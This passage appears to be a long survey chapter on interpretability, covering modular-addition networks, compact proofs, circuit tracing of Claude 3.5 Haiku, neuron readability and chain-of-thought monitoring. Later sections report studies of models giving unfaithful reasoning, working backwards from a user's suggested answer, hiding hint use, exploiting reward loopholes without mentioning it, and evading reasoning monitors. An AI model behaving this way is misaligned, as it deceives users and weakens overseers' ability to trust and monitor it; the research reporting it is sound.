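The sum 9 + 5 on an ordinary clock shows the steps. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° (cosine 0, sine −1) and 5 is at 150° (cosine −0.866, sine 0.5). The identities give a cosine of 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. An answer c then scores 0.5 cos(30°c) + 0.866 sin(30°c). The score is 1 for c = 2, about 0.87 for the neighbouring answers 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is directly opposite 2.

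With 113 numbers, the points on the circle are so close together that at any single frequency two wrong answers score 0.998, just below the right answer's 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, its total is about 1.4, while the right answer's is 5.

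### What happened when the researchers removed parts

The first clue was that activity throughout the network rises and falls at regular intervals as the inputs increase. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, showed only six sizable frequencies in the embedding, and later parts of the network use five of them. The network's scores also fit the method. There are about 1.4 million of them, 113 for each of 12,769 input pairs, and a sum of five cosines with five fitted coefficients accounts for 95% of their variance. In the feed-forward block, 433 of the 512 units each closely follow a simple combination of sines and cosines at a single frequency.

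A formula can fit a network's activity without describing how the network gets its answers, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured its loss, the error that training reduces. The ten directions in the table are patterns of activity in the feed-forward block, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each of the five frequencies.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
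| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the feed-forward output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than it would by giving all 113 answers equal probability, which would produce a loss of about 4.7. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The small improvements in the middle of the table matter less because the loss was already almost zero, but they suggest that the discarded parts were mostly noise.

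Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. For about 1,400 passes the network only memorised. Over the next 8,000 it developed the five-frequency calculation, although its results on unseen pairs hardly changed. When the training penalty on large weights then removed the memorised answers, accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. So people can sometimes explain the course of training afterwards, even if, as Stein and Raidl argue, they cannot anticipate it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) adds that, in simpler networks without attention, the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network comes to use.

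### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some of them use a different method. They named the method of adding angles the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

A Pizza network takes the point halfway between its two inputs, which lies inside the circle. For 9 and 5 on the ordinary clock, this midpoint is (−0.433, −0.25), at an angle of 210°. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the first pair adds up to 12 o'clock and the second to 2 o'clock. The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, a factor that shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite points.

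This factor let Zhong and colleagues tell the methods apart, since the score of the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs only in a Pizza network. In a network whose attention was fixed to weight both inputs equally, they kept one circle of the embedding at a time. The Pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula for 75%. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one method to the other. Some networks used both methods, or something more complicated. All of them had learned the same task, so an observer could not infer the method from the task.

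Nanda and colleagues had described their network as fully reverse-engineered, but there was still a gap. They showed what goes into the feed-forward block and what comes out, but not how its units produce the trigonometric result. These units can only add up weighted inputs and replace negative totals with zero. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for Pizza networks. Each unit contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral:

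∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Here φ goes once around the circle, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The integral doubles half the summed angle to give the full summed angle, as the Pizza method requires.

Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the final scores of their main Pizza network, while the Pizza formula explained 86%. The Clock formula fit better because the network also had weaker waves at twice each main frequency, which strengthen the right answer when the inputs are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues had seen such extra circles and judged that they didn't contribute significantly to the final predictions, but their test kept one circle at a time, so it also removed whatever the extra circles contributed. A component with a negligible average effect can still matter for the inputs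 on which the main method fails.

The two methods may be versions of the same one. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5. Each frequency similarly narrows the answer to numbers that lie close together on its circle, and combining several frequencies singles out the right one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that the networks compute the same map from two angles to one, through different intermediate steps.

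The difference between Clock and Pizza matters for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong, because opposite numbers are a problem only for the Pizza. It has little bearing on why a handful of frequencies is enough.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests identify a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same outputs but different intermediate results, so one can ask which method the network uses.

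Researchers often first look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs on its own, and then work out what each unit in it does. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit allowed 536 consistent ways of labelling its units as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

Other researchers start from an algorithm and look for units that hold its intermediate results. To test a match, they copy those units' values from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, and both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements within the network.

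Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, argues that having several explanations of a model is not always a problem, because different explanations suit different questions. However, Méloux and colleagues held the question and the kind of simplification fixed, and most of their explanations still contradicted one another about which algorithm the network uses or where in the network it runs. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

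XOR is an easy test for an explanation because it has only four input combinations. An explanation of the modular addition network has to fit 1.4 million scores, which far fewer wrong explanations could do. Even then, the Clock and the Pizza show that a correct account of the outputs may not identify the network's method without a test that distinguishes the candidates.

Someone who only wants to predict or change a network's behaviour may not care which of the surviving explanations is true. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help identify the true one, since another may use only one more unit. They look instead to a stricter standard that requires an explanation to account for the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out.

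### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues make this requirement mathematical by trying to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Anyone can prove such a bound by running the network on every input, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove it with less work.

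Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs right. They all work in much the same way. Each network's single attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates.

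Each proof consists of a mathematical argument that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design, and a record of that program running on one network's weights. Gross and colleagues devised 102 such programs, which differ in how much they rely on the explanation. The table shows three of them, with the time one person would need to carry out each at one operation per second.

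| What the program does | Operations | Time for one person | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 2⁴⁷ | 4.5 million years | 99.92% |
| Checks simple inputs with at most three different numbers, from which the rest follow | 2²⁵ | 13 months | 95.3% |
| Also uses the fact that attention favours larger numbers, and assumes the worst about small deviations | 2²¹ | 24 days | 70.2% |

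Understanding the network thus replaces a calculation that nobody could survey with one that a patient person could do by hand in under a month. The shorter proof gives a weaker guarantee because it cannot rule out mistakes on the remaining 30% of inputs, though the networks are as accurate as before. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of similar length, they got better guarantees for networks whose attention more closely matched the simple description.

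The guarantee weakens because no network follows its description exactly. The errors may largely cancel in practice, but unless someone can show why, a proof must allow for the worst case, in which they all compound in the same direction. If a description is accurate to within 10% at each layer, the worst-case error is a factor of 1.1³, or about 1.33, over three layers and about 450 over 64 layers, the depth of the Qwen model that Solberg used. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in their one-layer networks, where the worst-case error for one component was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

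### When a description can replace a survey

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) shows how such a proof deals with what a description leaves out. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues first build an idealised network that follows the description exactly. Suppose it gives the right answer a score of 10 and the highest-scoring wrong answer a 6, a lead of 4. They then calculate how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the differences can reduce the lead by at most 3, the real network must also choose the right answer. If they could reduce it by 5, the proof fails for that input, though the network may well be right.

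A short description of the network's method can replace examining every step only if it comes with a bound on how much everything it omits can affect the output. Removing the omitted parts and seeing no drop in performance is a weaker check, because it covers only the inputs that someone tried. This weakness hardly matters for addition modulo 113, where researchers can try every pair of numbers, but they can test a language model on only a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

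Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had given different explanations of such networks, but neither explanation alone was enough to prove a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. These failed proofs exposed a gap in the researchers' understanding, because many of these networks turned out on inspection not to fit the explanation.

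They also repeated the interventions that one of the earlier teams had used to test its explanation, but on a network for which that explanation could not be true. The results still supported the explanation, which is good evidence that a wrong explanation can pass such tests. A failed proof does not refute an explanation, because the proof may have relied on a more pessimistic assumption than necessary. Even when a proof succeeds, the explanation may not be the only one, since two different descriptions might both lead to good guarantees.

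The proofs also guarantee much less accuracy than the networks achieve. When Yip and colleagues tried every input, the rectangles in their main Pizza network approximated the integral with an error of 3% to 5%. Their short proof could guarantee only an upper bound of 48% to 70% on that error, depending on the frequency.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues also argue, in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), that nobody can objectively verify or compare such explanations without a formal framework, and they propose one that weighs faithfulness against complexity. Compact proofs are hard to use in practice because researchers have had to write a new one by hand for every network and task.

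*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this, using a general recipe that could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. A crosscoder is a second network that researchers train to describe the activity of many layers as a combination of features, which ideally correspond to recognisable concepts. In a test on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the recipe gave meaningful limits on the error within single feed-forward layers, but none for the model as a whole.

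Much of the error arises where several features affect the same unit. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only about 30% of the total feature strength at a typical unit. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, but the limits for the whole model were still too loose to be useful. For large language models, researchers instead trace some of the paths that lead to a particular answer, without proving that the rest of the network does not matter.

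## How Claude reaches an answer, and how it says it does

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of the calculation inside the model and found that it used a different method.

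They used circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Nanda and colleagues had explained how their small network adds any two numbers, but circuit tracing explains one output at a time. Researchers choose a prompt and a token the model produced in response, then look for the internal steps that led to that token.

### A readable replacement for part of the network

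Many of the units in a language model's feed-forward blocks, usually called neurons, respond to several things that seem unrelated. Ameisen and colleagues therefore did not try to read the neurons directly. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward blocks with units of its own, called features. Its training minimises

imitation error + λ × sparsity penalty.

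The imitation error is the squared difference between the blocks' real outputs and the imitated ones, summed over all layers. The sparsity penalty grows as more features become active, and λ sets its weight. The penalty is included because a person can look through a few hundred active features but not millions. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and its outputs differ from the real ones by about 22% on a normalised scale. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. If those texts are all about Texas, for example, researchers call the feature "Texas".

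Swapping the transcoder in for the feed-forward blocks produces a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for half of the prompts. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add corrections, called error nodes, that make up the difference between the real and imitated outputs. They also copy the original model's attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the earlier ones. The replacement then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is no evidence that the two models calculate in the same way.

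If the attention pattern is held fixed, one feature's influence on another equals the first feature's activity times the weight of the connection between them. Each feature adds up the influences on it, as a perceptron adds up its weighted inputs. An attribution graph shows every such influence as an arrow, and the arrows lead from the words of the prompt to the output.

Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of arrows. To find the important ones, a program first works out what share of each node's input comes from each other node, ignoring whether the influence is positive or negative. If A is the table of these shares, A² gives the influence along two-step paths, A³ along three-step paths, and so on, so the total is

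A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The program removes the nodes with the least total influence on the output. For one prompt, a light pruning left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87 for how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounted for. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers change the activity of a group of features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features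 and activated "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised the sentence about Dallas, it would have had no "Texas" step to replace. But the graph also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 has separate paths for the size of the answer and for its last digit. On one path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for "the sum is about 92". On another, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate one for that combination of digits, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify the right one, which here is 95.

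The feature for the combination "6 and 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues give a reason why the model needs such entries. Before its threshold, a feature's activity is a sum of contributions from its inputs, say u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second. Suppose that a feature tried to detect directly that two numbers add up to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

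[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore cannot build a general "sum is 5" feature from the separate numbers in one step. It first needs features for narrower combinations.

Suppressing the "ends in 6" features shut down the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

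The answer 98 does not rule out carrying, because a child who misread 36 as 39 would also get 98. The features for "about 92" hardly changed, which is stronger evidence against carrying. In the school method the tens digit depends on the carried 1, so disrupting the last digits should have disturbed it. Replacing "ends in 9" with "ends in 0" would be a sharper test. The school method would then give 36 + 50 = 86, whereas an unchanged estimate of 92 combined with a last digit of 6 would give 96.

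The same table entry is active in texts that contain no sums. One such text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, and the model has to predict the volume's year, 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

Ameisen and colleagues discuss other research that describes addition in language models as a version of the Clock method from the modular addition networks. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a clock with ten hours tracks the last digit and one with a hundred hours can give a rough size. But this is another case where more than one account fits the same behaviour.

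The model's account is partly right. Both methods look up 6 + 9 to get the final 5, but the graph has no step that corresponds to carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed that the graph for the sum was essentially the same in the conversation where they asked for the explanation. They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the sums came out right, and nothing in that process made the explanation match the calculation.

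### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got what they call satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, so they show that certain mechanisms exist in the model but not how common those mechanisms are. Even a successful graph covers only a small fraction of what the model does with the prompt.

The most serious gap is attention. The graphs show what information moves from one token to another but not why it moves, because the researchers copy the attention pattern from the original model. For some prompts this leaves out everything of interest. When the model had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, it correctly chose B, 1945. According to the graph, it answered "B" because of a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but the graph does not show how the model knew that 1945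 was right. Ameisen and colleagues later found by hand three "correct answer" features that play a part, but they are unsure how these work.

Error nodes are another gap, since nobody can interpret them. In a request with deliberately garbled spelling, almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The graphs also show only active features, but explaining an answer can require inactive ones. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people suppress them and the model answers "basketball". Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing the question with one about an invented name, Michael Batkin.

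The labels can also be wrong. Working from ordinary text, the researchers first labelled one arithmetic feature "sum ends in 5" when it was actually a "6 and 9" feature. In arithmetic, they could test a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Mistakes are probably more common for features related to refusal or honesty, which nobody can test on every case. Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

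The interventions are weaker evidence than they may seem. The researchers usually change whole groups of features at once, often to several times their normal strength, and choose the range of layers where the change has the most effect. Some agreement with the graph is automatic because the procedure prevents side effects within that range. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The swap from Texas to California is more convincing than most of these tests because it tested a prediction of a specific new answer from the original model.

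In May 2025, Anthropic released software for tracing open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), so other researchers can repeat such tests. But the gaps remain, because they come from the method.

### Whether single neurons are readable

Circuit tracing uses an artificial set of features because its developers thought the model's own neurons were too hard to interpret. The usual explanation for this difficulty is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

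By 2024 and 2025, many researchers had also become disappointed with features. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams mapped the same model and got different features, and that many features were vaguer than their labels. A feature labeled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no evident connection.

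In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata had helped establish the older view, and a well-known example used to support it was a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron does not respond to dobermann faces, although dobermanns look more like foxes than cars do.

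Other neurons come to respond to things related to what they already respond to, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. One language neuron responds to the letters "iy", to "diy", and to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that responds to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses, and to some Bengali. The decoded addresses and the translated Bengali turned out to be "pr" words too.

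In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model.

As thezvi points out, the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The two figures come from different models, and counting poles makes the task easier, because a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two successes. A fairer comparison comes from GPT-2 XL itself, where Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, which is still a large improvement. Random variation is only about four percentage points either way, so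 the figure depends mainly on what the person judging accepts as one meaning.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and worked out the modular addition network, thinks Cammarata accepts too much. He thinks several of the examples still look like neurons with more than one meaning. His objection has some force, because people who look long enough can often find a common theme in a mixed set of texts. A good way to guard against this is to use the proposed meaning to predict which new inputs will activate the neuron. The decoded web addresses pass this kind of test because the "pr" explanation came before the decoding. In November 2026, Anthropic researchers reported independent support for part of Cammarata's view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

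The evidence is mixed. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with the neurons of the same models, and the features scored considerably better on automated measures of interpretability. Cammarata would presumably answer that tools have improved since then. The technical paper with the full audit had not appeared when IBTimes UK reported on the essay.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could trace a model's own neurons without worrying that a replacement calculates differently, but they would still have to find out how the neurons work together. Nanda also objects, Hindustan Times reports, that a sensible label for a neuron does not guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may do something else in combination with others. And if 70% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, that still leaves about 92,000 that do not.

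### Simpler networks and the difficulty of finding circuits

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero (about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models). Each neuron has only a few connections, so the network is less likely to mix unrelated calculations.

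Gao and colleagues tested the models on simple Python tasks, such as ending a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that began it. In a sparse model, one neuron detects that there is a quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. This circuit is small enough to draw on a page. When the researchers fixed everything outside it at its average value, the model could still do the task.

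Across the tasks, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so nobody could currently build a competitive language model this way. Researchers also designed these networks to be readable, so the results give little reason to expect equally tidy circuits in Claude.

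There may be no quick way to find the best circuit in an ordinary network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), studied tasks such as finding the smallest part of a network that produces a given output on its own. The obvious method is to try every combination of parts. A graph with 55 nodes, the size of the pruned example above, has 2⁵⁵ combinations, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than 1,100 years.

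A cleverer method might do much better on a particular network, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that for many versions of the task, no method can be fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Several versions remain hard even if the network is shallow, the circuit is small, or an approximately smallest circuit is enough.

Some weaker tasks are easy, such as finding a circuit that works and contains at least one part it cannot do without. Suppose researchers put the 55 nodes in any order and keep only the first k. The output is right with k = 55 and wrong with k = 0, so somewhere in between, adding a single node changes it from wrong to right. Researchers can find such a node in six tests by halving the range each time. The resulting circuit may still contain many superfluous parts.

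These theorems concern the worst case, and training may produce networks that are much easier to explain. Sparse training is meant to produce such networks. The theorems also don't conflict with Cammarata's claim, since labelling neurons one by one does not require searching over combinations. But they are a reason to doubt that readable neurons would make complete explanations easy, because someone with a correct label for every neuron would still have to work out which combination of them produced an answer.

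### Nearer-term tools

On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey, who led the study of Haiku, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its aims. Its main goal had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason is that Claude and other systems have already misbehaved, in some cases by attacking real computer systems, and investigators want to know why. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

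Natural language autoencoders, one of the newer tools, translate a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The method uses two copies of the language model. The first receives a list of numbers from inside the model and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reproduce the numbers. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score, trains both copies to make the reproduction as close as possible.

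A close reproduction shows that the description carries information about the numbers, but not that every sentence in it is true, because a false detail may only slightly reduce the second copy's accuracy. The training also does not directly require the text to be readable, though in practice it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked important findings by other methods. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

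Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool, the J++ lens. It applies one fixed matrix at each layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. In their tests, it detected the intermediate results of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions of the lens did.

These tools describe what a model represents at one point, but not how it got there or what it will do next, so they leave out much of what circuit tracing set out to explain. That may not matter to an investigator who only wants to know whether the model represented its situation as a test. Humphreys left open which elements of a process are epistemically relevant, and most of the model's multiplications are not relevant to this investigator's question.

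### Written reasoning as an account of the steps

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like a record of the steps, and anyone can read it without special tools. It is a faithful explanation only if it describes what produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing in a few cases to compare how Haiku reached an answer with how it said it did. When Haiku had to work out the square root of 64, the graph matched the written calculation. In another problem it had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it could not do unaided. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, as though it had calculated it. In radians the true value is about 0.76. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, since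 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4 or for 5 moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the user's answer, the written calculation changed to match. The graph did not show why the model relied on the user's answer, because that depends on attention, which the graph does not explain.

Tracing works on too few prompts to show how often this happens. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured it from models' outputs in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models that write out their reasoning, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. In one of the six kinds of hint, the user said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. In another, the answer appeared in data attached to the question. If a model changed from another answer to the hinted one when the hint was added,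 the researchers inferred that it had used the hint and checked whether its written reasoning included an acknowledgment of this.

The researchers corrected for the fact that models sometimes change their answers by chance. Suppose there are four options, and adding the hint moves 30% of the answers to the hinted option and 6% to the two other options between them. Chance then accounts for about 3% per option, so a tenth of the apparent uses of the hint are probably accidental. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 22.5% of the apparent uses, the corrected score is 22.5 ÷ 0.9 = 25%.

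Claude's actual score was 25%, and DeepSeek R1's was 39%. For hints that a model should disclose if it uses them, such as improperly obtained answers, the scores were 20% and 29%. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Claude's reasoning averaged about 2,060 tokens when it left out the hint and 1,440 when it mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Further training to get right answers helped at first, but the scores levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. Chen and colleagues also trained models in six artificial settings that contained an unintended way to earn a high score. The models learned to use it in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of them.

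These results show that when a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a hint, that is poor evidence that the model didn't use it. They don't show that the rest of the text is false. A model might not mention the professor but still report accurately which options it ruled out.

### When a task needs written reasoning

Copying a hinted answer takes almost no calculation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. But it has to write down intermediate results when a task is too long to do in one pass through its layers. For each token, information passes once through a fixed number of layers (64 in Qwen2.5-32B), and a result from the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes it as a token and reads it again.

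For example, each round of the rule x → 4x(1 − x), mentioned earlier, needs the result of the one before. A model might manage a few rounds within its layers, but for a thousand rounds it would have to write down intermediate values. Changing one of those values would change the final answer, so the text would be part of the calculation. The model's explanation of 36 + 59, by contrast, came after its answer.

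In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish written reasoning that rationalises an answer from written reasoning that computes it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested the idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by repeating the hint experiment with hints too complicated to use without working them out. The models almost always showed in their text that they had used the hint. This makes the low scores in the Anthropic test less worrying for misbehaviour that takes long planning, though they still matter for a bias that affects an answer in a single step.

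Later work has studied the more practical question of how well someone who reads the reasoning can tell what the model is doing. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested monitors that are themselves language models. They scored each monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it flagged by the share of good cases it left alone. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags 90% of the bad cases and 10% of the good ones scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Monitors that read the reasoning generally did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers, and longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. The training methods then in use did not seem to make models much harder to monitor.

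Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a problem for the argument from necessity, because as models become able to do longer calculations within their layers, fewer tasks require them to write the steps down. A monitor that worked well on one model therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

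Written reasoning can also be useful when it is a poor record of what the model did. Haiku was wrong to say that it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59, but its explanation is still a correct argument that the answer is 95, and a child can check each line. Readers can rely on that argument to confirm this sum, but they learn little from it about whether Haiku will add other numbers correctly, because the model will use its estimate and its table of digits again.

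## An aircraft collision-avoidance network checked against its requirements for every input

Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 is easy to check, but checking it confirms only one answer. An aircraft collision-avoidance system must give acceptable advice in every situation it could encounter. Researchers have proved that the ACAS Xu networks meet requirements of this kind.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers first stored its advice in a table of scores that takes up more than 2 GB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) explains that this was too large for the avionics of the time, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate the table. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied an early prototype with 45 networks, which together need less than 3 MB.

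Each network receives five numbers:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder (ρ)
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the drone's heading (θ)
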